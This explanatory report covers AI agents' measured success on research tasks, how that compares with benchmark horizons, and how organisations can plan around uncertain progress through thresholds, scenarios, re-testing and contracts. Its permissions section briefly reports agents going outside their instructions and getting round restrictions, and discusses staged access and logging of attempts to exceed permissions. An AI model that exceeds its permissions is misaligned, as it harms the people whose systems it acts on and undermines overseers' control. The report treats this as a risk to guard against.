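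### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI's November report estimates how often agents finished research tasks without human help. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks.

The figures behind the average differ widely between kinds of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with others from the same report, taken from TechRadar and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Communication, analysis and infrastructure are broad categories, and the other rows are specific tasks.

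| Kind of work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing inference code (for systems that run finished models for users) | 25% |

Agents did worst on inference code even though it is fairly easy to test, so ease of checking can't fully explain this order. One likely reason is that the work requires more knowledge of OpenAI's own systems, whereas an agent monitoring a training run can find most of what it needs in the run's logs.

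For its September report, which covers January to July, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify the work that researchers had given to coding agents, and grouped the tasks by the estimated time a human would need. METR, by contrast, timed people on the same tasks it gave to AI. OpenAI's success rates cover only tasks whose outcome the classifier could determine, and its monthly chart leaves out any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. According to Naam, the November report uses an updated version of this method.

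Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably tilts the sample towards work that is easy to check. It is usually clear whether a training run started, but often unclear whether a research plan was sensible. The work behind OpenAI's figures may therefore be closer to benchmark conditions than its researchers' work as a whole is.

Counting only unaided success understates how useful an agent is, because an agent that needs one correction can still save time. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. If that was also true in March, when the unaided rate was 13%, agents finished at least 26% of tasks of that length with or without help. This estimate is rough because it combines results from two versions of the method.

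Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) reports that OpenAI also warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. This could raise the success rate even if the agents stayed the same. For example, if researchers delegated only monitoring (79% success) and inference code (25%), increasing monitoring from 20% to 40% of the tasks would raise overall success from 36% to 47%.

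The September report gives some reason to suspect such a shift. In January, researchers mainly used agents to write research and infrastructure code. By August, every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring, which are among the kinds of work where agents succeed most often. But researchers were also delegating higher-level and longer tasks, which would lower the success rate. Measuring the agents' improvement would require comparing their success on the same kinds of task in both months.

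### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* uses OpenAI's data and a similar chart that Google DeepMind published with Gemini 4 Argon to estimate, for each company, the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. It compares these estimates with the 80% horizon implied by the ECI, using the rule that the horizon doubles with every five ECI points. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

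| Company | 80% horizon at work | Benchmark-based estimate is higher by a factor of | Benchmark-based estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 9 minutes | 41 | 6.2 hours |
| OpenAI | 16 minutes, after adjustment | 33 | 8.8 hours |

He also argues that the gap is growing. That claim concerns OpenAI, because Google's chart covers only one period.

Part of the gap may come from whose working time is being measured. METR times skilled people who are new to the code, and in a small comparison by Kwa and colleagues, such newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. If OpenAI's and Google's estimates describe their own experienced staff, dividing by 5 to 18 reduces OpenAI's gap to a factor of between 1.8 and 6.6, and Google's to between 2.3 and 8.2. If the estimates describe newcomers, the whole gap remains. OpenAI's September report refers only to the time "a human" would take,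 so it is unclear which group its estimate describes.

Naam estimates that the effect of familiarity with the work is up to tenfold and argues that the gaps are much larger than that. The disagreement is therefore about what remains after correcting for familiarity.

The choice of an 80% success rate also matters. To see this, we can place OpenAI's two ranges at their geometric midpoints (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and draw a logistic curve through each month's success rates.

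| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon at OpenAI | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| 80% horizon at OpenAI | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

A benchmark horizon that doubled every 3.6 months would have grown 3.8-fold over the same seven months. At an 80% success rate, the gap between that horizon and the horizon at work roughly tripled, which supports Naam. At a 50% success rate, the horizon at work doubled every five months, so the gap grew by only about half. As with Claude Opus 4.5 on METR's tasks, most of the improvement was on longer tasks, which flattens the curve of success rate against task length and holds the 80% horizon down.

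The 80% horizon is also much less certain, because estimating it means extending the curve to tasks about a tenth as long as those in the data. If October's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks had been 44% or 48% instead of 46%, the 80% horizon would have been 9 or 26 minutes. The 50% horizon would have changed proportionally much less, to 109 or 153 minutes. The curve's estimate of 16 minutes matches Naam's figure partly by coincidence, since his includes adjustments that this calculation leaves out.

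At 50% success, the gap is about 18-fold if GPT-6 Astra's horizon on METR's tasks is 40 hours. That is at the top of the range Kwa and colleagues found for how much longer newcomers took than maintainers. Familiarity could therefore explain the whole gap, but only if work at OpenAI depends on inside knowledge as heavily as the work in their most extreme example. If newcomers took only 5 times as long, a 3.6-fold gap would remain unexplained.

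Google's 9 minutes and OpenAI's 16 also both fall between 2 and 30 minutes, the range in which Nguyen and Fithian found that how long a task takes humans barely predicts how hard it is for AI. If OpenAI's tasks behave similarly, an agent could succeed about 80% of the time on both 3-minute and 25-minute tasks, so a small change in its success rate could move the horizon from one end of the range to the other. The difference between the two figures would then mean very little.

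Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. These problems matter most when the required success rate is high. If one request in ten is impossible, an agent has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than one in five is impossible, no agent can reach 80% on tasks of any length. Allowing for one impossible request in ten raises the October 80% horizon on the fitted curve from 16 minutes to 26.

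Someone comparing the model's ability with its benchmark scores should make this adjustment for impossible requests, because benchmark designers try to remove them. A manager estimating how many requests will be completed should use the unadjusted figure, since staff will keep making vague requests and tools will keep breaking.

Changes in what researchers delegate to agents make the growing gap harder to interpret. If researchers gave agents harder work of the same length between June and October, the months Naam compares, the agents improved more than their horizon suggests. If researchers moved towards monitoring and technical questions, the agents improved less than it suggests, and the gap grew faster than Naam thinks. Four months is also only long enough for about one doubling on the benchmark. Naam's evidence that tests overstate what agents do at work is therefore stronger than his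 evidence that the gap will keep growing.

### From more activity to more output

An organisation can complete more tasks without producing more of what it values. Suppose a software team starts using agents and makes twice as many changes to its code as the year before. The comparison isolates the effect of agents only if nothing else changed, or if similar teams without agents serve as a control. The count also doesn't show whether the changes were useful, or whether developers had begun to divide their work into smaller pieces.

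Counting output at later stages of production also helps. If the same team makes twice as many changes but only 25% more releases, each release contains 1.6 times as many changes as before (2 divided by 1.25).

Some of the extra changes may make the releases larger or better. But people also have to review and test code and decide what to release, and faster coding does not speed up those steps as much. Measuring several stages can show where extra work stops becoming extra output. It is less useful for judging value, especially for software that companies write for their own use, which has no sales or downloads to count.

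Earnings are further removed from test results than adoption is. Managers surveyed about whether AI has affected their company's earnings may not know what earnings would have been without it, and a yes-or-no answer can't show whether a small gain has become a large one. Forecasters who predict both adoption and earnings should treat them as separate questions.

In September, OpenAI published measures of activity among its own research staff, which it said were fairly easy to gather but hard to interpret. By August, the number of experiments per active experimenter had reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025, although computing power had also grown. Fewer researchers were asking for technical help in one of the main internal channels, and one team had stopped holding office hours. These changes suggest that agents were answering questions that colleagues used to answer,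 which the researchers' success rates alone would not prove.

OpenAI surveyed 101 members of its research staff on what they would give up to keep advanced coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If output were proportional to headcount, someone willing to lose 40% of the team would have to believe that agents make the remaining people at least 1.67 times as productive (1 divided by 0.6). The answers show that researchers value agents highly, but the choice was hypothetical, and output is rarely proportional to headcount.

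The change looks smaller in the quality of the company's models, which are its final product. Agents' running time per researcher rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per calendar day between May and October. OpenAI's models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the ECI. Epoch AI's public estimate, from late 2024 onwards, is 14 points a year, but the two indexes use different benchmarks. So far, a forecast of OpenAI's progress based on the elevenfold increase in agents' running time would have been far too high, though much of the recent agent work may not have reached a finished model yet.

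### Converting a benchmark forecast

A forecaster estimating success at a particular kind of work can start with how easily someone can check the result. If a program or an expert can check it soon after the agent finishes, a time horizon is a reasonable starting point. If nobody will know for months whether the result was good, as when choosing a research direction, a horizon from software tests provides almost no information. The forecaster then needs results from that kind of work, even if there are only a few.

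The next step is to allow for context. Estimate how long the task would take a skilled newcomer, because that is what METR's hours measure. For a self-contained task this may be close to the time your own staff need. For work on unfamiliar company software, multiply the staff's time by 5 to 18, with 10 as a middle value. Then use the logistic curve, which for a task of t hours and a 50% horizon of h hours can take the form:

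p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

OpenAI's October figures give a slope b of about 0.66. The estimate should be lower if real work is messier than the benchmark. Kwa and colleagues found that success rates were eight percentage points lower for each extra messy feature, which is about a third of a log-odds unit near 50%. Subtracting in log-odds keeps the estimate between 0 and 100% even when the success rate is close to either limit.

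OpenAI's tasks provide a rough check on the method. With GPT-6 Astra's horizon of 40 hours, a newcomer ratio of 10 and one extra messy feature, it predicts success rates of 48% and 37%. The actual rates were 46% and 35%. The close match is only weak support because the slope comes from the same data, and a different ratio or number of messy features would have fitted less well.

The last step is to decide what success rate the work requires, which depends on the cost of errors. Let V be the time the task takes by hand, c the time spent instructing the agent and checking its work, and L the average extra cost of a failure, beyond redoing the task. The agent saves time if:

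p > (c + L) / (V + L)

Suppose a company wants agents to fix faults in its billing software at the end of 2026. Each repair takes the company's programmers an hour, so a newcomer might need 10 hours. With the 85-hour horizon projected earlier for 31 December, the curve gives a success rate of 80% for a 10-hour task. The work has three more messy features than the average benchmark task, which lowers the estimate by one log-odds unit, to 60%.

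If the times are the same as in the earlier example of a one-hour task (15 minutes for instructions and checks, and another 30 for each failure), the agent saves time at any success rate above 50%, so it is worth using at 60%. But billing errors can be expensive. If one failure in ten reaches customers and costs the company the equivalent of ten hours' work, that adds an average of 60 minutes to each failure and raises the required success rate to 70%.

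A 70% success rate on this work requires a horizon of about 164 hours, which is 0.95 doublings more than the 85 hours projected by the benchmark forecast. At one doubling every 3.6 months, agents would reach it in April 2027. If a newcomer would need only 5 times as long as the company's programmers, agents would already be good enough at the end of December. If the newcomer would need 18 times as long, agents would not be good enough until July. The company could narrow that range by timing a few skilled newcomers on its own repairs.

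## How an organisation that uses agents can plan

The company with the billing software could have a good enough agent in December, in April or only in July, and it has to decide about staff, contracts and tools before it knows which. It can still make most of those choices well if it works out which of them depend on the date and what a mistake would cost. One way to do this takes six steps:

1. List the decisions that depend on what agents can do.
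2. Sort them by how much each would cost to reverse.
3. Write a slow, a trend and a fast scenario.
4. Choose actions that are acceptable in all three.
5. Fix triggers, which are observations chosen in advance that set off a planned decision.
6. Re-test at each relevant release.

### Testing a plan instead of trusting a forecast

These steps draw on research on deep uncertainty, where people do not know, or cannot agree on, how likely different futures are or how their actions lead to results. Forecasting agent ability often involves this kind of uncertainty. METR's January data alone supported year-end forecasts that differed almost sixfold.

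In *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) describe robust decision making, a method they developed at the research organisation RAND. It starts from a proposed plan and looks for futures in which the plan fails, whereas planners usually pick the action that suits their best estimate of the future. The planners first set out their goals, choices and uncertainties. Analysts then run a model on hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions and search the results for the conditions that distinguish failures from successes. The planners change the plan to deal with those conditions, weigh the cost of the changes, and repeat the process until they are satisfied.

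The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water supplier in Southern California, used the method on a 25-year plan it had drawn up in 2005. The researchers tested the plan in 200 simulated futures. In nearly 120 of them, it cost at least 20% more than the original estimate. The plan performed poorly only when three things happened together: less rain fell, less of that rain reached the groundwater, and climate change affected imported water more than expected.

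The researchers then kept the plan's early actions but had the agency compare supply with demand every five years and respond if the gap passed a set limit. These checks and planned responses accounted for most of the reduction in high-cost futures, cutting the number to about 30. The agency also chose to expand its recycling and storage programmes early, which brought the number down to 25.

The same method can expose an assumption that nobody has examined. In 2007 the US Congress was debating whether to renew federal support for terrorism insurance. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office assumed that the government would pay uninsured owners nothing after a large attack, and concluded that the programme would cost taxpayers money. Lempert and colleagues varied 17 assumptions and found that assuming almost any other level of compensation reversed that conclusion.

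A company planning for agents has no tested model of AI progress to run 200 times, and the number of futures in which a plan fails doesn't give the probability that it will fail. The company also has to review its plan far more often than every five years. But it can find out which uncertain numbers affect the result most by trying a few values for each in a spreadsheet.

### Sorting decisions by the cost of reversal

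The list should name decisions, such as renewing a contract, rather than topics such as "AI strategy". The table gives typical examples.

| Decision | What reversal costs | When to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Which model handles a task | A few hours, if the old model is still available | After a re-test |
| Whether to build an internal tool | The hours already spent | After estimating how long the tool will stay useful |
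| Whether to sign a long contract | The remaining payments | After comparing it with a shorter contract in each scenario |
| Whether to close a team | Months of hiring, and knowledge that may never return | After a sustained record of live work |
| Whether to let an agent act on live systems | Possibly unlimited, if the agent deletes or discloses something | After separate tests of its behaviour |

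Forecasts matter most for the decisions in the middle of this table. The company can just try a model, because a wrong choice does little harm. For the last two decisions, no forecast is reliable enough to replace evidence from the company's own work.

### Three scenarios and a contract

An organisation can start planning from published scenarios. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) has five, grouped by whether AI progress has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030. *AI Scenarios 2030* attaches no probabilities to them and recommends using them to stress-test policies by checking which scenarios each plan would work in and which it would fail in. It also suggests testing plans against shocks, including failed policies, trends that stop and unexpected events.

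Scenarios for 2030 are too distant for next year's budget, so a company has to write its own, which it can do by changing the doubling time. The billing company's agent needs a 70% success rate, which corresponds to a horizon of about 164 hours, and the projection for 31 December 2026 is 85 hours. Suppose the company now pays outside programmers to make the repairs, and can renew their contract for a year at $60,000 or month by month at $6,000 a month (these prices are invented). With the monthly contract, it stops paying after the month in which an agent becomes good enough.

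| Scenario | Doubling time | Agent good enough | Monthly contract | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1.8 months | February 2027 | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| Trend | 3.6 months | April 2027 | $24,000 | $60,000 |
| Slow | 7 months | July 2027 | $42,000 | $60,000 |
| No further progress | – | Not in 2027 | $72,000 | $60,000 |

If progress stops, the monthly contract costs $12,000 more than the one-year contract, but the one-year contract could waste $48,000. The company can choose the monthly contract without deciding which of the three scenarios is most likely.

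The last row is easy to forget. When the UK's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the government scenarios, it assumed high AI capability and tested its policies only against the three futures with advanced AI. It reasoned that the open question for health care is how the system uses AI and who benefits. This is a sensible way to find the pressures that advanced AI would create, but a health service that counts on savings from agents should also test its budget against slow progress.

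Uncertainty about the company itself can matter more than which scenario occurs. In the slow scenario, the agent is good enough by the end of 2026 if newcomers take 5 times as long as the company's own programmers, but not until January 2028 if they take 18 times as long.

Sometimes no action is acceptable in all three scenarios. The company then has to choose between plans that can each go badly, so estimates of how likely each scenario is become useful again. The company can also keep a choice open, for example by paying for a break clause in a contract. It should compare the price of that flexibility with the loss it might prevent.

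### Triggers that leave time to act

Adaptive pathways, a method that grew out of Dutch water management, also covers the order and timing of decisions. Planners first identify the conditions under which the current arrangement would stop meeting its goals, and use scenarios to estimate when those conditions might arise. They then map which actions could follow and which early choices would rule out later ones. Finally, they monitor a few indicators, each with a trigger value that leaves enough time for the next action to take effect.

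Suppose the billing company needs three months to write instructions, build a test copy of the software and train reviewers before it can use agents. If it waits to start until an agent succeeds on 70% of repairs, it will be three months late. Based on the curve fitted earlier, it should start when the agent reaches 66% in the slow scenario, 61% on trend and 52% in the fast scenario. Preparation costs little compared with the repairs, so the company should start at about 50%. The estimate for the end of December is 60%, so it should start now.

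Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, argues that seeking predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous. This is a fair warning about plans that depend on one forecast, but without any forecast of the pace of progress, the billing company could not tell how early to set its trigger.

A good indicator changes often enough to show a trend. Flood planners have found that rare extreme events make poor signals, since years can pass without one even as the risk grows. Serious agent failures are poor signals for the same reason. The share of tasks that reviewers have to correct gives earlier warning, because staff can measure it every week.

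The company also needs a threshold for dropping an agent, set well below the threshold for adopting it. If an agent's true success rate is 70%, its measured rate on a test of 40 tasks has a standard error of about seven percentage points. With a single threshold of 70% for both decisions, chance alone could make the company adopt and drop the same agent several times. Adopting at 70% and dropping at 55% avoids most of these reversals.

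### Re-testing a new model

Developers recommend that customers test replacement models themselves. OpenAI advises running representative requests on the old and new models and comparing their outputs, speed and cost before switching live work to the new one.

In an invented example, a company keeps 40 tasks from its own work, with agreed standards for a pass. The old model solves 24 (60%) and the new one 31 (77.5%). The 95% interval is about 45% to 74% for the old model and 62% to 88% for the new one. Because the intervals overlap, someone might conclude that the test detected no difference between the models.

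That comparison wastes information, because both models attempted the same tasks. On most tasks they had the same result, which does not help to tell them apart. Suppose the new model solved 9 tasks that the old one failed, and failed 2 that the old one solved. If the models were equally good, each of these 11 tasks would be equally likely to favour either one, like the toss of a coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 9 to 2, in either direction, is:

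p = 2 × (1 + 11 + 55) / 2^11 = 134 / 2,048 = about 0.065

The three numbers in brackets count the ways in which one model could do better on 0, 1 or 2 of the 11 tasks. The result just misses the usual threshold of 0.05, but that threshold is a convention unrelated to the company's costs. If the company had no prior opinion about which model was better, the chance that the new one is better, given these 11 tasks, would be about 98%. The size of the improvement is much less certain and could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 30 percentage points.

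The company should therefore switch wherever it can easily switch back, and keep the old model available for a few weeks. It should not close a team or sign a long contract because of this result. Before doing either, it should test another 40 tasks. If the pattern held, with 18 gained and 4 lost in total, p would fall to about 0.004. The company has to set the number of extra tasks in advance, because adding tasks until the result looks significant makes a false positive more likely.

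Staff should also read the records of the 11 tasks on which the models differed, especially the two that only the new model failed. If both involve the same customer system, the new model may have a weakness that doesn't show in the average. Some of the differences may also be due to chance, since an agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Running the old model twice on the same tasks shows how many results change by chance.

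Testing every release in full would take too much reviewer time. endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models* lists eight OpenAI releases between 29 September and 19 November 2026, including image and voice models. If a reviewer needs half an hour per task, testing all eight on 40 tasks would take 160 hours. The company can sensibly test only releases that could replace a model it uses or help with a task just below its threshold. Ten tasks are enough to spot an obvious failure, so the other 30 can wait until the model passes the first ten.

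Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. With a 5% significance threshold and seven tests a year, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 30% even if no model differed from its predecessor. A second test on fresh tasks removes most of them.

### Deciding which tasks to delegate

An overall score does not settle which tasks to hand over, because failures cost more on some tasks than on others. The break-even rule from the billing example therefore gives each kind of task its own threshold. With S for the hours a success saves, F for the hours a failure loses and r for the hours of review, the average saving at success rate p is pS − (1 − p)F − r, and delegation pays if:

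p > (F + r) / (S + F)

With S = 3 and r = 0.5, the threshold is 50% if a failure loses two hours and about 81% if it loses ten. The table divides the 40 invented tasks into four kinds, all with the same S and r.

| Kind of task | Hours lost by a failure | Threshold | Old model | New model | Delegate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering suppliers' questions | 2 | 50% | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | Already did |
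| Matching invoices to orders | 2 | 50% | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 | Yes, from now on |
| Summarising contracts | 4 | 64% | 5 of 10 | 6 of 10 | No |
| Changing payment records | 10 | 81% | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 | No |

The new model did better on every kind of task, but it changes only the decision about whether to delegate invoice matching. Delegating that work would have lost half an hour per task with the old model and saves an hour and a half with the new one. The new model succeeds as often on payment records as on invoice matching, but delegating payment records would still lose about six minutes per task.

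Ten tasks of each kind are too few for a close decision. A score of 8 out of 10 is compatible with a true success rate from 49% to 94%. Even 10 out of 10 is compatible with a rate as low as 72%, so it would not show that an agent had passed the 81% threshold. Showing that would take 17 successes in a row. A company should spend most of its testing time on tasks where an error is expensive and the agent is near the threshold.

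An organisation can also lower the success rate it requires without waiting for a better model. If reviewers spend a full hour on each change to a payment record and catch enough errors to cut the average loss from ten hours to four, the required success rate drops to 71%. More review helps only up to a point, because delegation can't save time overall once review takes up all the time that a success saves.

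### Building a tool or waiting for a release

Companies often build software to make up for what agents can't yet do, and a new release can make it redundant. Suppose a tool costs 600 hours to build and saves 100 hours a month. If each month brings the same chance q that a release makes the tool redundant, it lasts 1/q months on average and saves 100/q hours. It pays for itself on average only if:

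100/q > 600, so q < 1/6

An organisation can estimate q from how often a relevant model appears. The lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index has changed about every seven weeks, or 0.62 times a month. If one in four new leaders would make the tool redundant, q is about 15.5% and the tool saves 645 hours on average, slightly more than the hours spent on it. If one in three would make it redundant, the tool saves only about 480 hours.

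A tool can also be likely to lose money even when its average return is positive. At 15.5% a month, it has only a 43% chance of lasting the six months it needs to recover its cost. The average is positive because such a tool occasionally lasts for years. A company that builds many of them can rely on the average, but a small firm building one may prefer not to take the risk.

Construction time weakens the case for building. If the tool takes two months to build, a release may make it obsolete before anyone uses it, and the break-even chance falls from one in six to about one in eight. The latter figure excludes any hours the company saves by stopping work early.

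Robust decision making can handle the uncertainty in the other numbers by testing the decision across a range of values. With three values each for the work the tool requires (500, 600 or 900 hours), the monthly saving (60, 100 or 140 hours) and the chance of redundancy (one in 12, 8 or 4), the tool saves time overall in 14 of the 27 combinations. That includes eight of the nine combinations where the chance of redundancy is one in 12, but only one of the nine where it is one in four. The monthly saving matters almost as much, as the tool saves time overall in only two of nine cases at 60 hours and seven of nine at 140. Underestimating the work required matters less, so a manager should spend more time estimating how long the tool will stay useful and how much people will use it than refining the estimate of that work.

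A smaller tool is often the safer choice. One that takes 150 hours to build and saves 60 hours a month will, on average, save more time than it took if its chance of becoming redundant in any given month is below 40%. Some parts of a large tool, such as clean data, clear instructions and a set of test tasks, will also help the next agent, so the company should build those first.

### Prices, retirement dates and loss of access

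A company that rents a model has to replace it on the supplier's timetable. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's schedule and Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, and apply to the API, the service through which a customer's software calls the model.

| Model | Notice given | Shutdown | Days of notice | Approximate age at shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 Sep 2026 | 30 Nov 2026 | 61 | 14 months |
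| GPT-5 | 11 Jun 2026 | 11 Dec 2026 | 183 | 16 months |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 Oct 2026 | 14 Jan 2027 | 92 | 21 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23 Nov 2026 | 22 Jan 2027 | 60 | 14 months |
| GPT-5.1 | 1 Oct 2026 | 1 Apr 2027 | 182 | 17 months |

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model. OpenAI promises six months for generally available models, three for specialised versions and perhaps two weeks for previews, unless safety or legal concerns require it to move faster. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o nevertheless got only three months. A bank that needs four months to approve a new model can't wait for Anthropic's notice. It should plan from the earliest possible retirement date, which Anthropic lists for each current model and usually sets one year after release. For Claude Fable 5.2, that date is 9 November 2027.

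Suppliers can give much less notice when they remove a model from their own apps. On 29 January, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o and three other models from ChatGPT on 13 February, with no change to the API at that time. According to OpenAI's release notes, it removed GPT-5.4 from the Codex coding agent on 31 August for users signed in through ChatGPT, a month after announcing the change. Customers had to check their default settings, custom agents and scheduled tasks for the old model name.

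When a model is retired, fine-tuned versions of it, which customers have trained further on their own examples, also stop working. OpenAI also set 30 November as the closing date for its Agent Builder and its model-testing service. A company that kept its only copy of its test tasks in the testing service had to move them. Old results are also worth saving, because nobody can re-run a retired model.

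A model can also change while its name stays the same. On 7 October, OpenAI pointed the name "chat-latest" to a newer model. Software that uses such a name gets improvements automatically, but its behaviour can change before anyone at the company has tested it with the new model. For work that matters, companies should use a name that refers to one fixed version. Even then, the supplier may change what the API accepts. Anthropic has removed three settings that controlled the randomness of a model's output, and requests that include them now return an error.

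Many companies depend on a model through another firm's product. The automation company Make warned in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that customers' workflows would fail if they still used Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 after that date. A company that checked only its own software would miss such a dependency.

Model prices can fall or rise. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% in July. O'Reilly's *Radar Trends to Watch* (2026) noted that Claude Opus 4.7 splits text into more tokens than earlier models, which amounts to a price increase because customers pay per token. Companies should therefore track the cost of a completed task, including review. If an attempt costs $5 and half an hour of review costs $30, an 80% price cut lowers the total by only 11%. The same cut matters far more for bulk work that staff check by sampling.

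A commercial dispute can end access too. On 28 August, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would stop supplying models to the coding tool Cursor. It said it could not be confident that the new owner would respect its terms, and proposed a cutoff of 12 November, 76 days later. OpenAI then extended the deadline, and on 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement that keeps the models available, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*. Cursor's customers could not have known that this would happen, but those who had already tested another model could wait and avoid the expense of moving everything in September, which turned out to be unnecessary.

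A company can decide whether to keep a second supplier ready by comparing the hours this takes with the hours it would otherwise expect to lose. Suppose keeping a second model tested takes 10 hours a month, or 120 hours a year. An 18-day loss of access, like the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June, covers about 13 working days. If agents save the company 20 hours a day, it would lose 260 hours, so the second supplier is worthwhile only if the chance of such a loss is at least about 46% a year. If agents save 100 hours a day, a chance of about 9% is enough.

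The two suppliers also have to be independent. Two products that run on the same model would fail together, and a government order could affect several American developers at once. An open-weight model on the company's own computers is weaker, but no supplier can withdraw it. It may be good enough to keep essential work going for a few weeks.

### Staff and permissions

Managers can overestimate how much staff time agents free up. Suppose a team delegates 200 invoice-matching tasks a month at the 80% success rate in the delegation example. The 160 successes save 480 hours, but reviewing all 200 tasks takes 100 hours, and the 40 failures take up another 80. A manager who cut 480 hours of staff time would be 180 hours short, which is more than one full-time job.

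The people who review an agent's work also need to understand it. In one of the Government Office for Science's scenarios, employers stop recruiting beginners but still need experts, and shortages appear as experienced people leave. A single company can have the same problem if it gives agents all the simple work that new staff used to learn from. Having junior staff do some of those tasks by hand takes a few hours a week, and it also maintains the skills the company would need if it lost access to its agents.

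The World Economic Forum's *Here are four ways AI and talent trends could reshape jobs* (2026) bases its scenarios on the pace of AI progress and the readiness of the workforce. Training reviewers, moving people between teams and leaving some vacancies open are useful however fast AI progresses. Dismissals are much harder to undo, so they should depend on months of live results rather than a forecast or a single re-test.

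An organisation should decide whether to widen an agent's permissions separately from whether to upgrade its model. A better model raises p, the chance of success, while wider access raises F, the damage from a failure. Suppose an agent that can only suggest changes loses two hours when it fails, but one that can delete customer records loses 100 hours on average. With the same saving and review time as before, the required success rate rises from 50% to almost 98%, so an agent that improved from 80% to 95% would still fall short.

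A capable agent may also go outside its instructions, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.1 Astra. A more capable agent can get around a restriction in ways that a weaker one would miss, as in the July attack on Hugging Face. The Government Office for Science expects the performance and safety of AI systems to become harder to evaluate as the systems become more capable.

A company can widen an agent's access in stages. The agent first reads data, then proposes changes, then makes changes that a person has approved, and finally makes changes without approval where staff can undo them. At each stage, the company needs to record what the agent tried to do as well as whether it finished the task. If the agent never tries to exceed its permissions in 300 test runs, the true rate of attempts could still be as high as about 1%, which would mean up to about ten attempts a month at 1,000 tasks a month. Technical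 limits therefore have to stay in place even after a clean test, and a new model should start at an earlier stage than the one it replaces.

### Common planning failures

Some plans depend on a single forecast date. A company that had planned around Kokotajlo's previous forecast of an automated coder in late 2029 would have lost two years of preparation time by August 2026 because the forecast was revised, although nothing in the company's own work had changed. The revision would not have affected a plan with a trigger such as "when an agent completes half of our repairs".

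Other companies choose models using only public benchmarks. These help a company decide which models to test, but they don't include its own systems or measure how much errors would cost it.

Never re-testing is probably the most wasteful habit, because the loss does not appear in any account. A company that stopped trying agents for invoice matching after the old model failed would miss the chance to save an hour and a half on every later task. At 200 tasks a month, that is 300 hours a month, 15 times the 20 hours needed for a re-test.

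The opposite mistake is to rewrite the plan at every announcement. A company that did so on the news that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra would have had to do it again seven weeks later, when GPT-6.2 Astra came out. After an announcement, the company should re-test if the model meets its rule for testing, and change the plan only if the result reaches a trigger. It can review the triggers every three months, or sooner after a loss of access or a serious failure.

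## How developers and public bodies plan

A company that uses agents can wait for a release, test it and then decide. AI developers and governments often have to commit to plans before a capability exists, because safeguards take months to build, data centres take a year or two, and laws can take longer still. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold in one year and a hundredfold in two. At that rate, anyone planning two years ahead is preparing for agents very different from those they can test today.

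### Buying computing capacity

Anthropic has to reserve computing power before it knows how much revenue it will have to pay for it, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. The company's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and was running at about $10 billion a year in January. Two more years of such growth would bring it to $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Amodei would not order $1 trillion worth of computing power for that date, because the company would go bankrupt if its revenue reached only $800 billion. Revenue could easily fall further short, to $250 billion if it grew fivefold a year, or $100 billion if the expected growth came a year late.

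Amodei used simplified numbers to show how developers make or lose money. Suppose a developer pays $100 billion a year for computing power and earns $3 for every $1 of it used to serve customers. Any computing power that customers don't need goes to research. The middle row of the table is Amodei's example, and the other two apply the same ratio.

| Computing power used by customers | Revenue | Left for research | Profit or loss |
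|---|---|---|---|
| $25 billion | $75 billion | $75 billion | −$25 billion |
| $50 billion | $150 billion | $50 billion | +$50 billion |
| $75 billion | $225 billion | $25 billion | +$125 billion |

A developer that buys too little compute looks very profitable for a while. The harm shows later, when its models are weaker than its rivals', or sooner if it has to turn customers away. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic's paying customers were running into usage limits and outages.

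A standard rule from operations research, the newsvendor rule, gives the purchase that maximises expected profit. The buyer should cover demand with a probability of

profit lost per missing unit / (profit lost per missing unit + cost per unused unit)

In Amodei's example, a developer loses $2 of profit for each dollar of computing power it is short, and $1 for each dollar's worth it doesn't use. It should therefore buy enough to have a two-thirds chance of meeting demand, which is more than its median forecast. But this calculation gives every dollar lost the same weight, and a developer that could go bankrupt should buy less.

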